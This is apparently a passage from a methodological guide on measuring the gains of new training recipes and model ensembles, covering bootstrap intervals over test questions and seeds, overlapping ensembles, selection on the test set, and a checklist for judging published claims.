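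When the models had only the question and the answer options, the four ensembles averaged 83.0% accuracy with 7.4% high-risk errors, while the 34 models averaged 73.5% and 12.0%. Most of the 34 models aren't in any of the ensembles, and the smallest has only half a billion parameters. Part of the 9.5-point gain in accuracy therefore comes from choosing stronger models rather than from voting.

Wind and colleagues found that the ensembles did slightly worse than their own best members. On average across the four ensembles and three test conditions, the ensembles were less accurate and made more high-risk errors and more overconfident dangerous errors. The test has only 200 questions, and the 95% interval for one ensemble's accuracy runs from 81.1% to 90.6%, so small differences in individual comparisons mean little.

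On 5.9% of questions, all three members chose the same wrong option. These questions account for about a third of the ensembles' mistakes, and no voting rule can correct them. When the models also received retrieved reference articles, the figure was 6.5%. Each member would have made the same mistakes alone, although Wind and colleagues call this a new failure mode. The ensemble does add one danger, because a doctor may trust a wrong answer more when three models agree on it.

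### Test questions and training runs

The measured difference between the arms depends partly on which test questions the lab used and which models it happened to train. The bootstrap estimates this variation by resampling the data. For the questions, the lab draws 1,000 from its set of 1,000 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and then recomputes the difference. It repeats both steps a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form a 95% confidence interval.

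Resampling only the test questions doesn't capture variation between training runs, because the models stay the same. The lab has to resample the models too. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that resamples both and tested it on two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, with 25 seeds for each. One recipe trained on text with swapped pronouns from the start, and the other added a short phase of this training to ordinary models. The measure of bias, based on 60 occupations, was 0.192 for training from the start and 0.256 for the added phase.

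| What the bootstrap drew | p-value |
|---|---|
| Training seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

A researcher who drew only seeds would have reported a clear improvement, but with both sources of uncertainty included, about 13% of the draws showed the opposite effect.

If the new recipe continues training from the old models, each draw should use the same seeds for the old and new models. Sellam and colleagues did this when they compared the ordinary models with the same models after the short extra phase. Bias in the ordinary models ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed, but the average reduction of 0.162 was still clear (p = 0.001).

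Fitting the combining weights adds uncertainty too. Rozza and colleagues compared their weights with weights based on labelled answers and found that theirs led by 0.6 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.2. When they also repeated the fitting on resampled data, the interval widened, running from −0.6 to 2.0.

Random seeds and data sampling both add variance to scores, and which adds more differs between studies, so a lab can't assume that either is negligible. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that the starting weights contributed much less variance than the division of data into training and test sets. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, changing the seed moved scores by about twice the expected sampling error.

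If a lab draws five ensemble members with replacement from a pool of five, it gets only 3.4 different models on average. The duplicates reduce the benefit of combining, so the resampled ensembles are weaker than real ones. It is better to draw whole ensembles that share no members, or to use the method below.

### Ten models are not 252 experiments

A lab can form 252 different ensembles of five from ten models, but it can choose at most two that have no models in common. Two randomly chosen ensembles share 2.5 models on average, which is part of why their scores are similar.

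A simple approximation shows how much this matters. Suppose an ensemble's score is the average of independent contributions from its K members, each with variance σ² across seeds. The variance between newly trained ensembles is σ²/K. The expected variance between ensembles drawn from a pool of M models is only

(σ²/K)(1 − K/M)

For K = 5 and M = 10, this is half the true variance. If σ is 2 points, the standard deviation is 0.89 points across newly trained ensembles but only 0.63 across the 252 ensembles.

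Treating the 252 scores as independent experiments is a much larger error. It gives their average a standard error of 0.63/√252, or 0.04 points. The correct standard error is 2/√10, or 0.63 points, which is 16 times larger, because all the information comes from ten models.

When K equals M, the formula gives zero. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) repeatedly drew ensembles from a pool of 24 models, and the standard deviation of their scores fell from 0.273 with one model to zero with all 24. Combining models does make results steadier, but the standard deviation reaches zero because there is only one way to choose all 24. A second pool of 24 could score differently.

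The 252 ensembles are still useful because their average is a steadier estimate than the result from one arbitrary ensemble. To find the uncertainty of that average, the lab can leave out each of the ten models in turn and average the 126 ensembles that remain. It then adds up the squared deviations of these ten averages from their mean, multiplies the sum by 9/10 and takes the square root to get the standard error. This accounts for uncertainty from the training runs, but uncertainty from the test questions needs a separate bootstrap. Kim faced the same problem with 31,900 groups made from 30 models, so reported no p-values for the groups and checked the results by resampling models and leaving them out.

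### Choosing on the test set

If a lab tries 20 equally good settings and each score has an independent chance error of one point, the top-scoring setting will appear, on average, about 1.9 points better than it is. The same happens when the lab uses test scores to choose ensemble members, weights or a temperature.

This is easy to do by accident because there are so many possible ensembles. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tried every combination of 12 models on medical questions, which makes 4,083 ensembles with at least two members. They report the best ensemble of each size and state that its score is an upper limit because it was chosen in hindsight. A similar caution applies to *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test. Its best five-model vote scored 92.5%, compared with 90.0% for the best single model. The difference is about nine of 359 questions, and the researchers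 had searched for the best vote on those same questions.

A separate validation set solves this problem only if both arms can use it to select from equally large pools of models. Rozza and colleagues applied this principle even to unlabelled data. Their method could have learned from the answers to all the questions without seeing a label, but they restricted it to the half used by the methods it was compared with.

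### Reading common patterns

The table shows invented scores for three patterns, assuming that the differences are larger than chance would explain.

| Pattern | One model, old and new | Five models, old and new | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain with one model only | 60, 63 | 66, 66 | Use the new recipe to release one model. It adds nothing to an ensemble of five. |
| Gain with five models only | 60, 60 | 66, 69 | The new models combine better. Use the recipe only if all five will run. |
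| Gain that vanishes against a larger model | 60, 61 | 66, 68 | If one larger old-recipe model with the same running cost scores 70, deploy that model. |

In the third pattern, the new recipe is still better than the old one, and the lab should try it on the larger model too.

A gain that appears only with five models can also come from settings that suit ensembles. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on data in which about 40% of the labels were wrong. Single models made the fewest errors after about five passes through the data. Ensembles whose members had averaged weights did best after about 60 passes, by which point the single models had become worse. A new recipe that only trains for longer could therefore do worse than the old one with one model and better with five. Ranjan and colleagues recommend choosing such settings by the ensemble's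 score on validation data. A lab should choose the old recipe's settings the same way before crediting the new recipe for a gain.

When an interval includes zero, the lab needs to compare it with the smallest gain that matters. If that gain is two points, an interval from −0.5 to +0.9 rules it out, and the lab can drop the recipe. An interval from −1 to +5 doesn't settle whether the gain is large enough to matter, so the lab needs more test questions or more training runs.

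The first two patterns also need an interval for the interaction, which is the difference between the two gains. A gain of 2.0 points with five models may be significant while a gain of 1.5 with one model isn't, although the two are nearly equal. The lab should bootstrap this difference before claiming that a recipe helps only ensembles.

### A checklist for published claims

| Question for the paper | Error it catches |
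|---|---|
| Do both sides use the same number of models and the same combining rule? | Crediting training with the combining effect |
| Is the reference the average member, the best member or a wider group of models? | Presenting a loss against the best available model as a gain |
| Does the paper also score single models from both recipes? | Promising an ensemble's gain to users who will get one model |
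| Is there a larger model with the same running cost? | Recommending an ensemble when one model would do better |
| Do all arms answer the same questions, with unreadable answers counted alike? | Giving one arm an easier test |
| Did both arms choose members, weights and temperature on the same validation data? | Mistaking luck or extra tuning for better training |
| How many ensembles share no members? | Counting overlapping ensembles as independent experiments |
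| Does the interval cover both test questions and training runs? | Generalising from one lucky set of questions or seeds |
| If the paper claims no difference, does the interval exclude the smallest gain that matters? | Treating an inconclusive test as proof of equality |
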